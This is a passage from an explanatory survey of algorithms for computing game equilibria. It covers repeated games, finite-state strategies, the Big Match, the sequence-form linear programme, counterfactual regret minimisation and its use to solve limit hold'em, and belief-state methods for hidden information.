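| D, D | none | (0, 0) and (2, 2) | (0, 0) and (1, 1) |

Both original pairs reappear, so W is self-generating, and all five pairs in the last column are equilibrium payoffs. The pair (2.5, 0.5), for example, arises when player 1 defects once while player 2 cooperates, and both cooperate from then on. Players keep the promises in W by using grim punishment, which means playing C while the promise is (2, 2) and D forever once it drops to (0, 0). For other discount factors, the promise of 2 is large enough to sustain cooperation if 2 ≥ (1 − g)/g, which means g ≥ 1/3.

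Below 1/3, no other scheme of promises can produce cooperation either. A player would play C only if promised more than 2. If both played C, their promises would add up to more than the 4 they can earn together. So at most one player cooperates in any round, and the two together earn at most 2 per round. Promising one player more than 2 would then leave the other with less than 0, but that player can get at least 0 by always playing D.

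A solver finds the set of equilibrium payoffs by starting with every payoff pair the game can produce and applying B repeatedly. Each step removes payoffs that depend on promises nobody could keep. In the dilemma above, the lowest possible payoff is −1, for a player who always cooperates with a defector. With g = 1/2, the lowest payoff in the set rises to −1/2 after one step and −1/4 after two, and it approaches 0. Coleman and Sargent ran the calculation in a notebook for a dilemma that pays 9 for mutual cooperation and 3 for mutual defection, with g = 0.75. The lowest payoff in the set was 2.71 after 10 steps, 2.98 after 20 and 2.999 after 30.

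This reduction preserves every equilibrium payoff, although it doesn't list all the strategies that lead to the same payoff. In the two-round example of the previous section, the possible promises for the second round are a payoff of 3 to each player or 1 to each player. A solver can find all pure-strategy equilibrium payoffs with 18 checks, one for each combination of first moves and promise, instead of solving 512 games.

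### Computing the set in practice

The set of equilibrium payoffs can have an irregular shape with gaps, which makes it hard to store. Economists usually assume that players see the result of a public lottery before each round and can use it to choose between promises. They can then promise any average of two payoff pairs in the set, so the set becomes convex, with no gaps or dents.

Judd, Yeltekin and Conklin (2003), in *Computing Supergame Equilibria*, compute one convex set that contains all the equilibrium payoffs, another that lies inside the true set, and strategies that produce the payoffs. For the outer set, the program encloses the payoffs with straight lines facing in a fixed number of directions:

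1. For each direction and each pair of current moves, it solves a linear programme to find the furthest payoff pair that these moves can produce with promises from the current set.
2. It moves the line for that direction to the furthest point that any pair of moves reaches.
3. It repeats both steps until the lines hardly move.

To find an inner set, the program shrinks the result by 2 or 3% and tests whether the smaller set is self-generating. If it is, every point in it is an equilibrium payoff. Abreu and Sannikov (2014), in *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with perfect monitoring*, found a game in which this test fails even though the smaller set contains only equilibrium payoffs. To fix this, they apply the operator several times and check whether the resulting sets together cover the starting set.

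The inner set matters because the true set can change abruptly. In the dilemma above, both players can earn 2 if g is exactly 1/3, but only 0 if g is 0.333, so a small numerical error could make a program accept cooperation when it is impossible. *Computing Equilibria of Dynamic Games* (Yeltekin, Cai and Judd, 2017) presents a method designed with such jumps in mind. It extends the calculation from repeated games to games with states, such as each firm's production capacity, which requires a separate set of promises for each state.

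With two players, Abreu and Sannikov found a much faster method. They proved that each corner of the final set comes either from repeating one pair of moves forever or from a promise that leaves at least one player indifferent between complying and deviating. There are at most three corners for each pair of moves. A market where two firms each choose among 15 quantities has 225 pairs of moves, and so at most 675 corners. Their program solved this game in 0.34 seconds, while a program using the 2003 method with 72 directions took almost seven minutes. The programs were written in different languages, so the comparison is rough.

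The limit on corners doesn't carry over to three or more players. The linear-programming method still works, but the payoffs form a solid with one dimension per player, and covering all directions takes many more programmes. Spacing the directions about 5 degrees apart takes 72 of them in two dimensions, about 1,650 in three and about 450,000 in five. Five firms with 15 quantities each have 759,375 combinations of moves, so a single step would need about 340 billion linear programmes, compared with 16,200 for two firms.

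A set of promised payoffs also doesn't directly specify what the players should do. Burkov and Chaib-draa (2010), in *An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games*, divide the space of payoffs into small cubes, discard those that cannot contain an equilibrium payoff, and extract strategies as finite machines.

### Strategies as finite machines

A *finite machine* has a fixed list of states, including a starting state. Each state specifies a move, and a rule gives the next state for each move the opponent might make. *Tit-for-tat*, a well-known strategy for the prisoner's dilemma, copies the opponent's last move and needs only two states, one that plays C and one that plays D.

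| Machine | State | If the opponent plays C, go to | If the opponent plays D, go to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | C (start) | C | D |
| Tit-for-tat | D | C | D |
| Grim punishment | C (start) | C | D |
| Grim punishment | D | D | D |

A two-state machine sorts all possible histories into two groups, however long the game lasts. There are only 64 such machines with a given starting state, while a player in five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma has 2^341 pure strategies. But a machine with few states cannot count very far.

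This limit can make cooperation stable in a game with a known last round, where backward induction rules it out. Muhammad and Joseph (2026), in *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs*, credit Abraham Neyman with showing this in 1985. Suppose the dilemma lasts 100 rounds without discounting, and each player may use a machine with at most 99 states. If both choose grim punishment, they earn 200 each. Defecting only in the last round would earn 201, but a machine that receives only C needs 100 different states to play C 99 times and then D. With fewer, it returns by round 100 to a state in which it has already played C, so it plays C again. Defecting earlier earns at most 199. Nimrod Megiddo and Avi Wigderson later extended the result to Turing machines of limited size.

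The effect is different if players can use as many states as they like but prefer fewer. In 1986 Ariel Rubinstein studied players who first maximise their average payoff and then minimise the number of states. When two grim machines meet, neither ever reaches its D state. Each player could save a state by switching to a machine that always cooperates, so the pair is no longer an equilibrium. But if one player always cooperates, the other does best by always defecting.

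In 1988, Dilip Abreu and Rubinstein showed that mutual cooperation can still be an equilibrium outcome if players choose their machines once, at the start. The punishment must come first, so that the players use the punishment state. Muhammad and Joseph analyse a "password" machine that starts in a D state, moves to a C state once the opponent has also played D, and returns to D if the opponent later defects. Two such machines defect once and then cooperate forever. Against a password machine, a machine that always plays C earns −1 per round because the password machine stays in its D state. One that always plays D gets 0 and 3 in turn, an average of 1.5.

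Suppose each state reduces a player's payoff by c per round. The password machine then earns 2 − 2c and the constant defector 1.5 − c, so the password machine does at least as well if c ≤ 1/2. Muhammad and Joseph's formula shows that no other machines can sustain mutual cooperation in this dilemma when c is higher. They also prove that any c > 0 eliminates some payoffs that are possible when c = 0. Before this reduction, always defecting guarantees at least 0 with one state, and no player can earn more than 3, so a machine in equilibrium has at most 1 + 3/c states. Only finitely many payoffs are therefore possible, compared with infinitely many when c = 0.

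Rubinstein also considered players who can replace their machines during the game. Once both password machines have reached the C state, each player can drop the D state and keep the same payoff, so cooperation breaks down at any positive cost c. Some less profitable arrangements survive. For example, the players can take turns defecting, which earns each of them an average of 1 per round, from alternating payoffs of 3 and −1. Both states are then in constant use, and the arrangement is stable if c is at most 1/2.

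These results depend on what counts as complexity. Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram counted the links between a machine's states as well as the states, and found that the players then play a one-round equilibrium in every round. In the prisoner's dilemma, they always defect.

### Finding a good machine

If players see everything and care about their average payoff in the long run, the best reply to a known machine is easy to find. The opponent's n states form a map, with an arrow for each move that takes the machine from one state to another. The best reply is to go to the loop with the highest average payoff and stay on it. A machine with at most n states can play this reply, because neither the route nor the loop has to visit any state twice.

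Hidden information makes the problem much harder. Bose, Ibsen-Jensen and Totzke, in *Bounded-Memory Strategies in Partial-Information Games*, prove that it is NP-hard to compute how well a single player can do without memory. In their proof, chance secretly picks one clause of a logical formula, and the player then sets the variables to true or false one at a time. The player wins if the clause comes out true, so a win is certain only if the player's choices make every clause true. Deciding whether such choices exist is a standard NP-complete problem.

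They also show that, for a fixed number of players, a program with polynomial memory can decide whether strategies within given memory limits form an approximate equilibrium. Without a limit on memory, the problem can be undecidable, meaning no program solves every case, even with one player who receives no useful information during the game.

Machines can also shorten strategies in a finite game tree. Černý, Bošanský and An (2020), in *Finite State Machines Play Extensive-Form Games*, group similar moves at different points of the tree, so that a state can specify "raise" wherever raising is possible. They also group observations, for example by treating bets of similar size alike. Any pure strategy can be written as a machine with about one state per information set, so using a machine shortens the strategy only if the solver considers just small machines. Their solver measures how each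 machine performs in the original game, not in a simplified version of it.

This makes some problems easier in theory, including the *Stackelberg* problem, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. Finding a Nash equilibrium remains as hard as before. In experiments, the Stackelberg algorithm came within 6.7% of the optimum and ran about 149 times faster than an exact method, while considering only 2 × 10^−7% of all strategies.

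### The Big Match

Players need memory in the prisoner's dilemma because they have to respond to each other's past behaviour. In the Big Match, a zero-sum game that Gillette introduced in 1957, one player needs memory even though there is nothing to reward or punish. In each round, player 2 secretly picks 0 or 1 while player 1 chooses whether to continue or stop. Stopping fixes player 1's payoff for all later rounds. Player 1 wants the highest possible long-run average payoff.

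| | Player 2 picks 0 | Player 2 picks 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 continues** | 1 in this round | 0 in this round |
| **Player 1 stops** | 0 in this and every later round | 1 in this and every later round |

Player 2 can hold the average to 1/2 by tossing a fair coin in every round. Player 1 can guarantee any amount below 1/2 if the game is long enough, so the value is 1/2. David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson proved this in 1968 with a strategy that depends on player 2's past choices.

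A positional strategy cannot guarantee player 1 a long-run payoff above 0. The position stays the same until player 1 stops, so the strategy must stop with the same probability in every round. If this probability is zero, player 2 can always pick 1, and player 1 gets 0 in every round. If it is positive, player 2 can always pick 0, and player 1 eventually stops and gets 0 from then on.

Knowing the round number doesn't help either. Suppose player 1 fixes in advance the probability of stopping in each round. Player 2 can pick 0 until the chance that player 1 will still stop later is tiny, and pick 1 from then on. Player 1 then almost certainly stops on a 0 or never stops, and both lead to an average of 0.

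Player 1 can solve the game by backward induction if the number of rounds is known. With k rounds left, player 1 stops with probability 1/(k + 1), which guarantees an average of exactly 1/2. In a 100-round game, player 1 stops in the first round with probability 1/101. This probability shrinks as the horizon grows, and in the limit player 1 never stops, which guarantees nothing. The game is also easy to solve with discounting. With g = 0.9, stopping with probability 1/11 in every round guarantees 1/2.

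If the end is unknown and there is no discounting, player 1 has to keep track of what player 2 has done. One of Blackwell and Ferguson's strategies stores only the difference between the numbers of 0s and 1s so far. This is much shorter than the history, but it can take 2t − 1 values by round t. *The Big Match in Small Space* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Koucký, 2016) reduced the memory needed over T rounds to an amount that grows only like log log T. No fixed number of memory states is enough without a clock.

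Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman (2018) proved in *The big match with a clock and a bit of memory* that if player 1 also knows the round number, two memory states, or one bit, are enough to guarantee any average below 1/2 in all sufficiently long games. Their strategy divides the game into blocks of rounds, each at least as long as the one before. In each block, it tests whether player 2 is picking 1 clearly more than half the time, which would pull player 1's average below 1/2. If this happens in a lasting share of the game, player 1 eventually stops, and the expected payoff from stopping is close to 1/2 or higher.

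The bit has to change at random, because with deterministic updates no finite memory would guarantee anything, even with a clock. Randomness lets a single bit carry rough information about a long count. For example, if the bit flips from 0 to 1 with probability 1/100 each time player 2 picks 1, the chance that it has flipped is 5% after five such picks and 95% after 300.

The clock takes memory too, unless player 1 can read the round number somewhere. Storing it takes about 20 bits after a million rounds, and more as the game continues, so the complete strategy is not a finite machine. The bit must also be private. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* shows that a clock and any fixed number of memory states are not enough in the Big Match if player 2 can see the memory. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman (2021) proved in *Absorbing games with a clock and two bits of memory* that a clock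 and three private memory states are enough to come as close as desired to the value of any two-player zero-sum game in which certain moves can fix every later payoff.

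## Hidden information and the loss of separate subgames

In the Big Match, player 2's choice stays secret only until the round ends, so a solver can still treat each round as a separate small game. In poker, a player's cards can stay secret until the last bet, or forever if someone folds. A solver then can't work through the game one position at a time, because the best play in one part of the game can depend on payoffs in a part that can no longer be reached.

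### The coin game

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) demonstrates this with a small zero-sum game. A fair coin lands heads or tails, and only player 1 sees the result. Player 1 can either sell the coin, gaining 0.5 if it shows heads and losing 0.5 if it shows tails, or play on. If player 1 plays on, player 2 guesses which side is up. Player 1 loses 1 if the guess is right and wins 1 if it is wrong.

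Suppose player 2 guesses heads with probability q. Playing on then earns player 1 an average of 1 − 2q with heads and 2q − 1 with tails. Player 1 compares these with the selling prices and picks the better option for each side of the coin.

| Player 2 guesses heads | Player 1 with heads | Player 1 with tails | Player 1's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | sells for 0.5 | plays on for 1 | 0.75 |
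| half the time | sells for 0.5 | plays on for 0 | 0.25 |
| a quarter of the time | gets 0.5 either way | gets −0.5 either way | 0 |
| never | plays on for 1 | sells for −0.5 | 0.25 |

If player 2 guesses heads with probability q, player 1 can average |q − 1/4|, so player 2 should guess heads a quarter of the time. Player 2 cannot do better, because player 1 can always average 0 by selling whether the coin lands heads or tails.

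If we swap the selling prices, so that heads costs 0.5 to sell and tails earns 0.5, the same calculation shows that player 2 should guess heads three quarters of the time. The part of the game where player 2 guesses has not changed. The answer depends on the price of a sale that did not happen, so player 2 cannot find it by studying only what can still happen.

Backward induction fails here because player 2 has to make the same guess after two histories, "heads, play on" and "tails, play on". The best guess depends on how likely each history is, which depends on how often player 1 plays on with each side, which in turn depends on the guess. Even knowing the equilibrium probabilities would not be enough to find player 2's strategy. In equilibrium, player 1 plays on equally often with heads and tails, so the coin is then equally likely to show either side and every guess earns player 2 an average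 of 0. But player 2 still has to choose q = 1/4, because player 1 could gain by changing strategy against any other q.

Formally, a subgame must contain all of an information set or none of it, so the coin game has no subgame smaller than itself. Brown and Sandholm use "subgame" more loosely to mean everything that can follow a given series of public moves.

### Sequences instead of strategies

A solver can avoid backward induction by listing every pure strategy of both players in a table. If the game is zero-sum, it can then find an equilibrium by linear programming, which maximizes or minimizes a linear formula under linear constraints. But the table is usually far too big. In Kuhn poker, each player has six information sets with two moves each, so each has 2^6 = 64 pure strategies. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) reports that Leduc hold'em,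 a research game with six cards and two betting rounds, has 288 information sets but over 10^86 pure strategies.

The *sequence form* replaces strategies with sequences of a player's own moves. A player with k independent two-way choices has 2^k pure strategies but only 2k + 1 sequences, two for each choice and the empty one. This count relies on perfect recall, under which each information set adds one sequence per available move. A Kuhn poker player has six two-way choices and therefore 13 sequences. In *Game Theory Explorer*, Savani and von Stengel (2014) work through a game in which one player has 16 pure strategies and nine sequences.

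A strategy gives each sequence a weight, which is the product of the probabilities of the moves in it. Suppose a player with the Queen checks with probability 0.6 and then calls a bet with probability 0.5. The weight of "check" is 0.6, and the weights of "check, call" and "check, fold" are 0.3 each. Any list of weights describes a strategy if it meets three conditions:

- The empty sequence has weight 1.
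- No weight is negative.
- At each information set, the weights of the sequences that end there add up to the weight of the sequence that leads to it.

To recover the probability of a call, divide 0.3 by 0.6.

The probability of a complete play is the weight of player 1's sequence times the weight of player 2's sequence times the probability of the chance moves. If one player's weights are fixed, the other's average payoff is therefore linear in that player's own weights, as linear programming requires. With move probabilities in place of weights, the formula would not be linear, because it would multiply several probabilities chosen by the same player. The sequence form compresses the strategies but merges no histories, so solving the game still requires the payoff of every complete play.

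### The linear programme

For the coin game, let u_H and u_T be player 1's payoffs from the two sides of the coin, each multiplied by its probability of 1/2. Player 2 chooses q, u_H and u_T to make u_H + u_T as small as possible, subject to

u_H ≥ 0.25 and u_H ≥ (1 − 2q)/2,

u_T ≥ −0.25 and u_T ≥ (2q − 1)/2,

with q between 0 and 1. In each line, the first constraint covers selling and the second covers playing on. The two selling constraints imply that the total is at least 0, and only q = 1/4 achieves this. The selling prices and the guess appear in the same problem, so a change in the prices can change the guess.

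In a larger game, player 2 chooses a weight for each of their own sequences and a number u(I) for each of player 1's information sets I. Each move that player 1 can make at I leads to some sequence s and gives one constraint:

u(I) ≥ (payoffs from plays in which player 1 makes no move after s) + (sum of u(J) over the information sets J that player 1 might face next).

Each of these payoffs is multiplied by player 2's weight and the probability of the chance moves. The programme minimises the sum of u over the information sets where player 1 first moves, plus the payoffs from any plays in which player 1 never moves. If player 2's weights were fixed, these constraints would amount to backward induction for player 1, with one number per information set. The programme also sets the weights to make player 1's result as low as possible. A matching programme finds player 1's strategy.

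I. V. Romanovskii published this approach in the Soviet Union in 1962, but it went unnoticed in the English-speaking world. Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel developed it independently in the 1990s. The programme grows in proportion to the game tree, so a two-player zero-sum game can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the tree, but without perfect recall the problem is NP-hard.

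Finding the best strategy that doesn't randomise can be harder. According to Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Finding Equilibria in Games of No Chance*, it is NP-hard if the game has chance moves, but they show that a version of backward induction works if there are none. At each information set, the solver rates each move by its worst outcome over the histories in the set and picks the move with the highest rating. The rating is accurate because the opponent can always steer play to the worst history. In the coin game, chance picks the side, so the rule is too pessimistic. It rates both guesses at −1 for player 2, but always guessing tails loses only 0.25 on average.

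In 2005, Andrew Gilpin and Tuomas Sandholm used the sequence form to solve Rhode Island hold'em, a small poker game designed for research. Farina (2023), in *Scalability-enhancing techniques*, gives the figures. The game tree has 3.1 billion nodes, and the original linear programme had about 91 million rows and as many columns. Merging hands that differ only in the names of the suits reduced it, without approximation, to 1.2 million rows and columns. Solving the smaller programme still took eight days and 25 gigabytes of memory. Efficient linear programming methods need memory that grows with the square of the number of information sets, so they cannot handle the poker games people actually play.

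### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced a method in 2007 that needs much less memory. It plays the game against itself many times and adjusts the probabilities at each information set separately. *Regret* measures how much better a player would have done with a different choice. The method works as follows:

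1. Give all moves at each information set the same probability.
2. For each information set I and move a, calculate the *counterfactual value* v(I, a). For each history h in I, take the probability that chance and the opponent make the moves leading to h, and multiply it by the player's average payoff from choosing a at h and then following the current strategy. Add up the results. This leaves out the player's own probabilities, as if the player had tried to reach I.
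3. Let v(I) be the average of these values, weighted by the current probabilities of the moves. Add v(I, a) − v(I) to a running total R(I, a).
4. In the next round, choose each move with a probability proportional to its total R(I, a) if that total is positive, and never choose moves with negative totals. If no total is positive, make all moves equally likely.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for many rounds, and return each player's average strategy. At each information set, a round counts in proportion to how likely the player's own moves were to lead there.

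In the coin game, the first ten rounds go like this:

| Round | Player 1 with heads | Player 1 with tails | Chance that player 2 guesses heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sells half the time | sells half the time | 1/2 |
| 2 | sells | plays on | 1/2 |
| 3–4 | sells | plays on | 0 |
| 5 | sells half the time | sells half the time | 0 |
| 6–8 | plays on | sells | 0 |
| 9 | plays on | sells | 1/2 |
| 10 | plays on | sells | 1 |

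In round 1, selling heads has a counterfactual value of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and playing on has a value of 0. Their average is 0.125, so selling gets a regret of +0.125 and playing on gets −0.125. In round 2, player 1 therefore always sells with heads and, by the same reasoning, always plays on with tails. Player 2 responds by guessing tails, and player 1 eventually responds to that.

The players keep reacting to each other, and neither strategy settles down. Over these ten rounds, though, player 2 guesses heads with an average probability of exactly 1/4, the equilibrium value. The average rises to 0.32 in round 11, when player 2 guesses heads again, but approaches 1/4 in the long run.

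Zinkevich and colleagues proved this convergence in two steps. A player's overall regret is the amount by which the best fixed strategy, chosen with hindsight, would have beaten the player's actual results. They showed that it is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the player's information sets. The solver can therefore reduce regret at each information set independently, even though it cannot solve any part of the game independently. They then showed that after T rounds, a player's average regret per round is at most

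D × N × √A / √T,

where D is the difference between the highest and lowest payoff, N is the number of the player's information sets and A is the largest number of moves at any of them.

If both players in a zero-sum game have low regret, their average strategies form an approximate equilibrium. Suppose player 1 earned u per round on average and each player's average regret per round is at most e. Then no strategy of player 1 earns more than u + e against player 2's average strategy, and player 1's average strategy earns at least u − e against any strategy of player 2. So if both play their average strategies, neither can gain more than 2e by switching.

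By this bound, halving the error takes four times as many rounds. For the coin game, D, N and A are all 2 for player 1, so guaranteeing a regret of 0.01 takes 320,000 rounds. The method usually does far better than the guarantee. Zinkevich and colleagues applied it to a simplified version of limit hold'em that grouped similar hands and had 1.65 × 10^12 states and 57 million information sets. In each round, the algorithm dealt cards at random and updated only the 18,496 states that could occur with those cards. After two billion rounds, which took less than 14 days on four processors, a perfect opponent could gain only 0.0022 small bets per hand within the simplified game. The general bound on the error was over a thousand times larger than the whole range of payoffs.

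### How limit hold'em was solved

Heads-up limit hold'em is a two-player version of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes and a limited number of raises. It has 3.2 × 10^17 states, far fewer than checkers, but it was solved eight years later. The game has 3.19 × 10^14 information sets. Relabeling the four suits in any of the 4! = 24 possible ways doesn't change the game, and merging hands that differ only in their suit labels leaves 1.38 × 10^13 information sets, a reduction by a factor of 23.

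Bowling and colleagues used a variant called CFR+, invented by their co-author Oskari Tammelin. It changes a single step. After each update, it replaces negative totals with zero:

R(I, a) becomes max(R(I, a) + v(I, a) − v(I), 0).

The coin game shows why this helps. By the end of round 4, player 2's total for guessing heads is −2.5. From round 6, player 1 plays on only with heads, so guessing heads would always be right, but player 2 keeps guessing tails until the total rises above zero. With CFR+, player 2 would have switched much sooner. In the 2017 version of their paper, Bowling and colleagues prove a limit on the regret of CFR+ too. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018) reports that CFR+ is often at least ten times faster than the original method, and that weighting rounds unequally can make it faster still.

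Storing two four-byte numbers for each move would have taken 262 terabytes. Compression reduced this to 10.9 terabytes, spread over the disks of 200 computers with 24 processor cores each. The team divided the game into 110,565 parts according to the early bets and the first shared cards. The computers could update these parts at the same time, but they could not solve any of them separately. In each round, they passed values back to a central machine, which updated the start of the game. The program ran 1,579 rounds in 68.5 days, using 900 core-years of computation.

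The resulting strategy loses at most 0.000986 big blinds per game more than a perfect one, where the big blind is the basic unit of the stakes. Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because nobody could notice this error in a lifetime of play, which they take to be 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million games. Luck changes the result of a single game by about 5 big blinds, and the average over 61 million games by about 5/√61,000,000 ≈ 0.00064. At the usual 95% confidence level, a player would need an average advantage of about 0.00105 to tell the strategy from a perfect one, which is more than the 0.000986 it can lose.

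The computation also proves that the dealer has the advantage, worth between 0.0877 and 0.0897 big blinds per game. It supports the common advice to open by raising or folding, since the strategy calls there only 0.06% of the time. The solution applies only from the start of the game, like the one for checkers. A strong solution isn't well defined here, because the value of a later position depends on the players' hidden cards and earlier strategies.

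### Newer solvers

Recent solvers make better use of graphics processors (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, rewrite CFR as a series of matrix operations. Their GPU program is up to 10,000 times faster than the versions in OpenSpiel, Google DeepMind's game-solving library, running on an ordinary processor. The approach also works for CFR+ and other variants. *GPU-CFR* (2026) reports an 80-fold speed-up from translating the game into a fixed series of GPU operations before the first round. It also cites a 2025 GPU solver for Pasur, a traditional card game.

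Most programs are faster if the players update their strategies in turn instead of simultaneously, and *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?* (2026) studies the reason. That paper also cites 2025 research on whether the players' latest strategies converge, not only their averages. A solver that can use the latest strategies doesn't have to store the averages. Bowling and colleagues skipped the averages because the latest strategies did well in their tests.

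Even with faster processors, a solver must store numbers for every information set. Heads-up no-limit hold'em, in which players choose the size of their bets, has about 10^161 of them. Programs such as Libratus, which beat top professionals at this game, therefore solve a simplified version in advance and solve parts of the game again during play. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) points out that changing a player's strategy at one point can change what is best both earlier and later in the game.

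### More players or other payoffs

The linear programme requires a two-player zero-sum game, in which player 2 maximises their own payoff by minimising player 1's. With other payoffs, these goals differ, and an equilibrium has to satisfy conditions for both players at once. One condition, that each player uses a sequence only if it is a best reply, is not linear, and finding an equilibrium becomes PPAD-complete, as in one-round games.

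The sequence form still keeps the problem as small as the tree. Savani and von Stengel's software uses it with Carlton Lemke's method, which starts from any pair of strategies and follows a path to an equilibrium. Such methods can take exponentially many steps but usually need few on random games.

With three or more players, the payoff formula multiplies the weights of several opponents, so it is no longer linear even from one player's point of view. Exact equilibria can require irrational probabilities. *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2025) proves that finding an exact equilibrium is complete for FixP, a class of problems that consist of finding a fixed point of a function built from arithmetic operations.

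Correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately recommends moves to the players, can be easier to find. A program can find one in polynomial time if the mediator recommends a move each time a player reaches an information set, but nobody knows whether a polynomial-time method exists when each player receives a complete strategy at the start.

Finding a *good* equilibrium is harder. The last column of the table covers deciding whether any equilibrium gives the players a total payoff above a given amount. The entries for correlated equilibria apply to games with chance moves and any number of players.

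| Type of equilibrium | Finding one | Finding a good one |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, two players | PPAD-complete | NP-complete |
| Nash, three or more players | FixP-complete | ∃R-complete |
| Correlated, one recommendation per information set | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Correlated, whole strategy at the start | unknown | PSPACE-hard |

The class ∃R contains the problems that a program can quickly translate into the question of whether some polynomial equations and inequalities have a solution in real numbers. It lies between NP and PSPACE. In one-round games, good correlated equilibria are easier to find than good Nash equilibria. Cheval and colleagues show that they are harder to find in sequential games where players receive whole strategies at the start, unless ∃R equals PSPACE.

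Counterfactual regret minimisation drives each player's average regret to zero whatever the payoffs and however many players there are. But the proof that the average strategies form a Nash equilibrium holds only for two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In other games, low regret guarantees only an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal picks a past round at random and each player uses their strategy from that round.

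Even an exact Nash equilibrium protects a single player less in these games than in two-player zero-sum games, where any equilibrium strategy guarantees the player at least the value of the game. In one round of the earlier game with moves C, D and P, both players get 0 if one follows the D equilibrium and the other follows the P equilibrium.

Programs nevertheless play some of these games extremely well. The poker program that beat professionals at multiplayer no-limit hold'em used methods from the two-player game. Researchers are still working on guarantees. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (2026) cites two methods that Sam Ganzfried published in June 2026 for computing Nash equilibria in games with hidden information and several players.

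## Beliefs in place of histories

Regret minimisation stores numbers for every information set, and longer games have more information sets because each player's own moves and observations also form a history. A player can often replace this history with a *belief*, a probability distribution over the game histories that may have occurred. A single player loses nothing by doing this, but it is much harder with several players because each player's belief depends on the others' strategies.

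### One player who cannot see everything

A prize worth 10 coins lies behind one of two doors, with equal probability. Before opening a door, the player can buy any number of hints for half a coin each. Each hint names the correct door with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Suppose the first hint is "left". Bayes' rule divides the probability that the prize is on the left and the hint says so by the total probability of this hint:

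0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

A second "left" hint raises the belief to 0.64/0.68 ≈ 0.94, while a "right" hint instead returns it to 0.5. In general, the belief depends only on how many more hints have favored one door than the other. Ten hints can form 1,024 sequences, but these lead to only 11 beliefs.

The belief contains all the information in the history that helps the player predict what comes next. Under any plan, later hints and the final payoff depend only on where the prize is, so two histories with the same belief give every later event the same probability. The coins already spent are a constant, so they don't change which plan is best. The player can therefore treat these histories as one, and a solver can find the best plan for each belief instead of each history.

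| Lead of one door | Probability of that door | Worth of opening it now | Worth of buying another hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 5 | 7.94 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 8 | 8.44 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 9.41 | 9.02 |

The player should buy hints until one door has two more hints in its favor than the other, then open that door. This plan needs only five beliefs, however many hints the player buys.

Researchers call such a problem a *partially observable Markov decision process*, meaning a Markov decision process whose state the player cannot see. The belief serves as the state instead, but beliefs form a continuous space. If the hints came from sources of different reliability, almost every history could lead to its own belief. A belief over N possible situations consists of N probabilities that add up to 1. Rounding them to steps of 0.1 leaves 11 beliefs for two situations, 92,378 for ten and about 90 billion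 for 52.

The average payoff of a fixed plan is a straight-line function of the belief. If p is the probability that the prize is behind the left door, opening that door is worth 10p and opening the right door is worth 10(1 − p). The value at any belief is the height of the highest line there, so a solver can store lines instead of a grid. But each plan adds a line, and the number of plans grows quickly with the horizon.

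### Beliefs about beliefs

A small bluffing game shows what changes with two players. Each player puts one coin into a pot. Player 1 then gets a card that player 2 cannot see, which is strong or weak with equal probability. Player 1 can fold and lose the coin, or bet a second coin. If player 1 bets, player 2 can fold and lose one coin, or call by adding a second coin. If player 2 calls, player 1 wins with the strong card and loses with the weak one.

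Player 1 should always bet with the strong card. If player 1 also bets with the weak card with probability x, the probability of the strong card after a bet is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5x) = 1/(1 + x). Player 2 must know x to calculate this, and player 1 must know what player 2 will believe to judge whether a bluff will work. If both players had hidden cards, each would need beliefs about the other's beliefs about their own card, and so on without end.

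A *public belief state* describes the game from the viewpoint of an outside observer who sees only public events and knows everyone's strategy. It consists of the public events so far and the probabilities this observer would give to each player's private information, such as a card. Each player can combine these probabilities with their own card to work out their own belief. They can also work out what the opponent would believe with any card, so the state doesn't have to list beliefs about beliefs.

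*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) uses a card game to explain how beliefs can replace histories. Each player is privately dealt one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a second version, only a referee sees the cards. On each turn, a player announces the probability of each move for every card they might hold. The referee then looks at the player's actual card and picks a move at random, using the probabilities announced for that card. If the players know each other's strategies, the two versions are strategically identical, but the second has no private information.

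For example, a player might announce "always raise with an ace, and raise a quarter of the time with anything else". If the referee then raises, the probability that the player has an ace increases from 4/52 to 4/(4 + 48/4) = 1/4. The state consists of the public moves and 104 probabilities, one for each card that each player might hold. A move in this game is a list of 156 probabilities, one for each of three actions with each of 52 cards.

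In a two-player zero-sum game, every public belief state has a single value under best play, as a chess position does. In the bluffing game, let b be the probability that player 1 holds the strong card after betting. The rest of the game is worth 1 to player 1 if player 2 folds and 2b − 2(1 − b) = 4b − 2 if player 2 calls. Player 2 chooses the smaller, so the value is min(1, 4b − 2).

### The common-information approach

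Control engineers developed the same idea for teams whose members see different things but share a goal. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) introduces an imaginary coordinator who sees only what all members know. The coordinator gives each member a *prescription*, a rule that assigns an action to each thing the member might privately observe.

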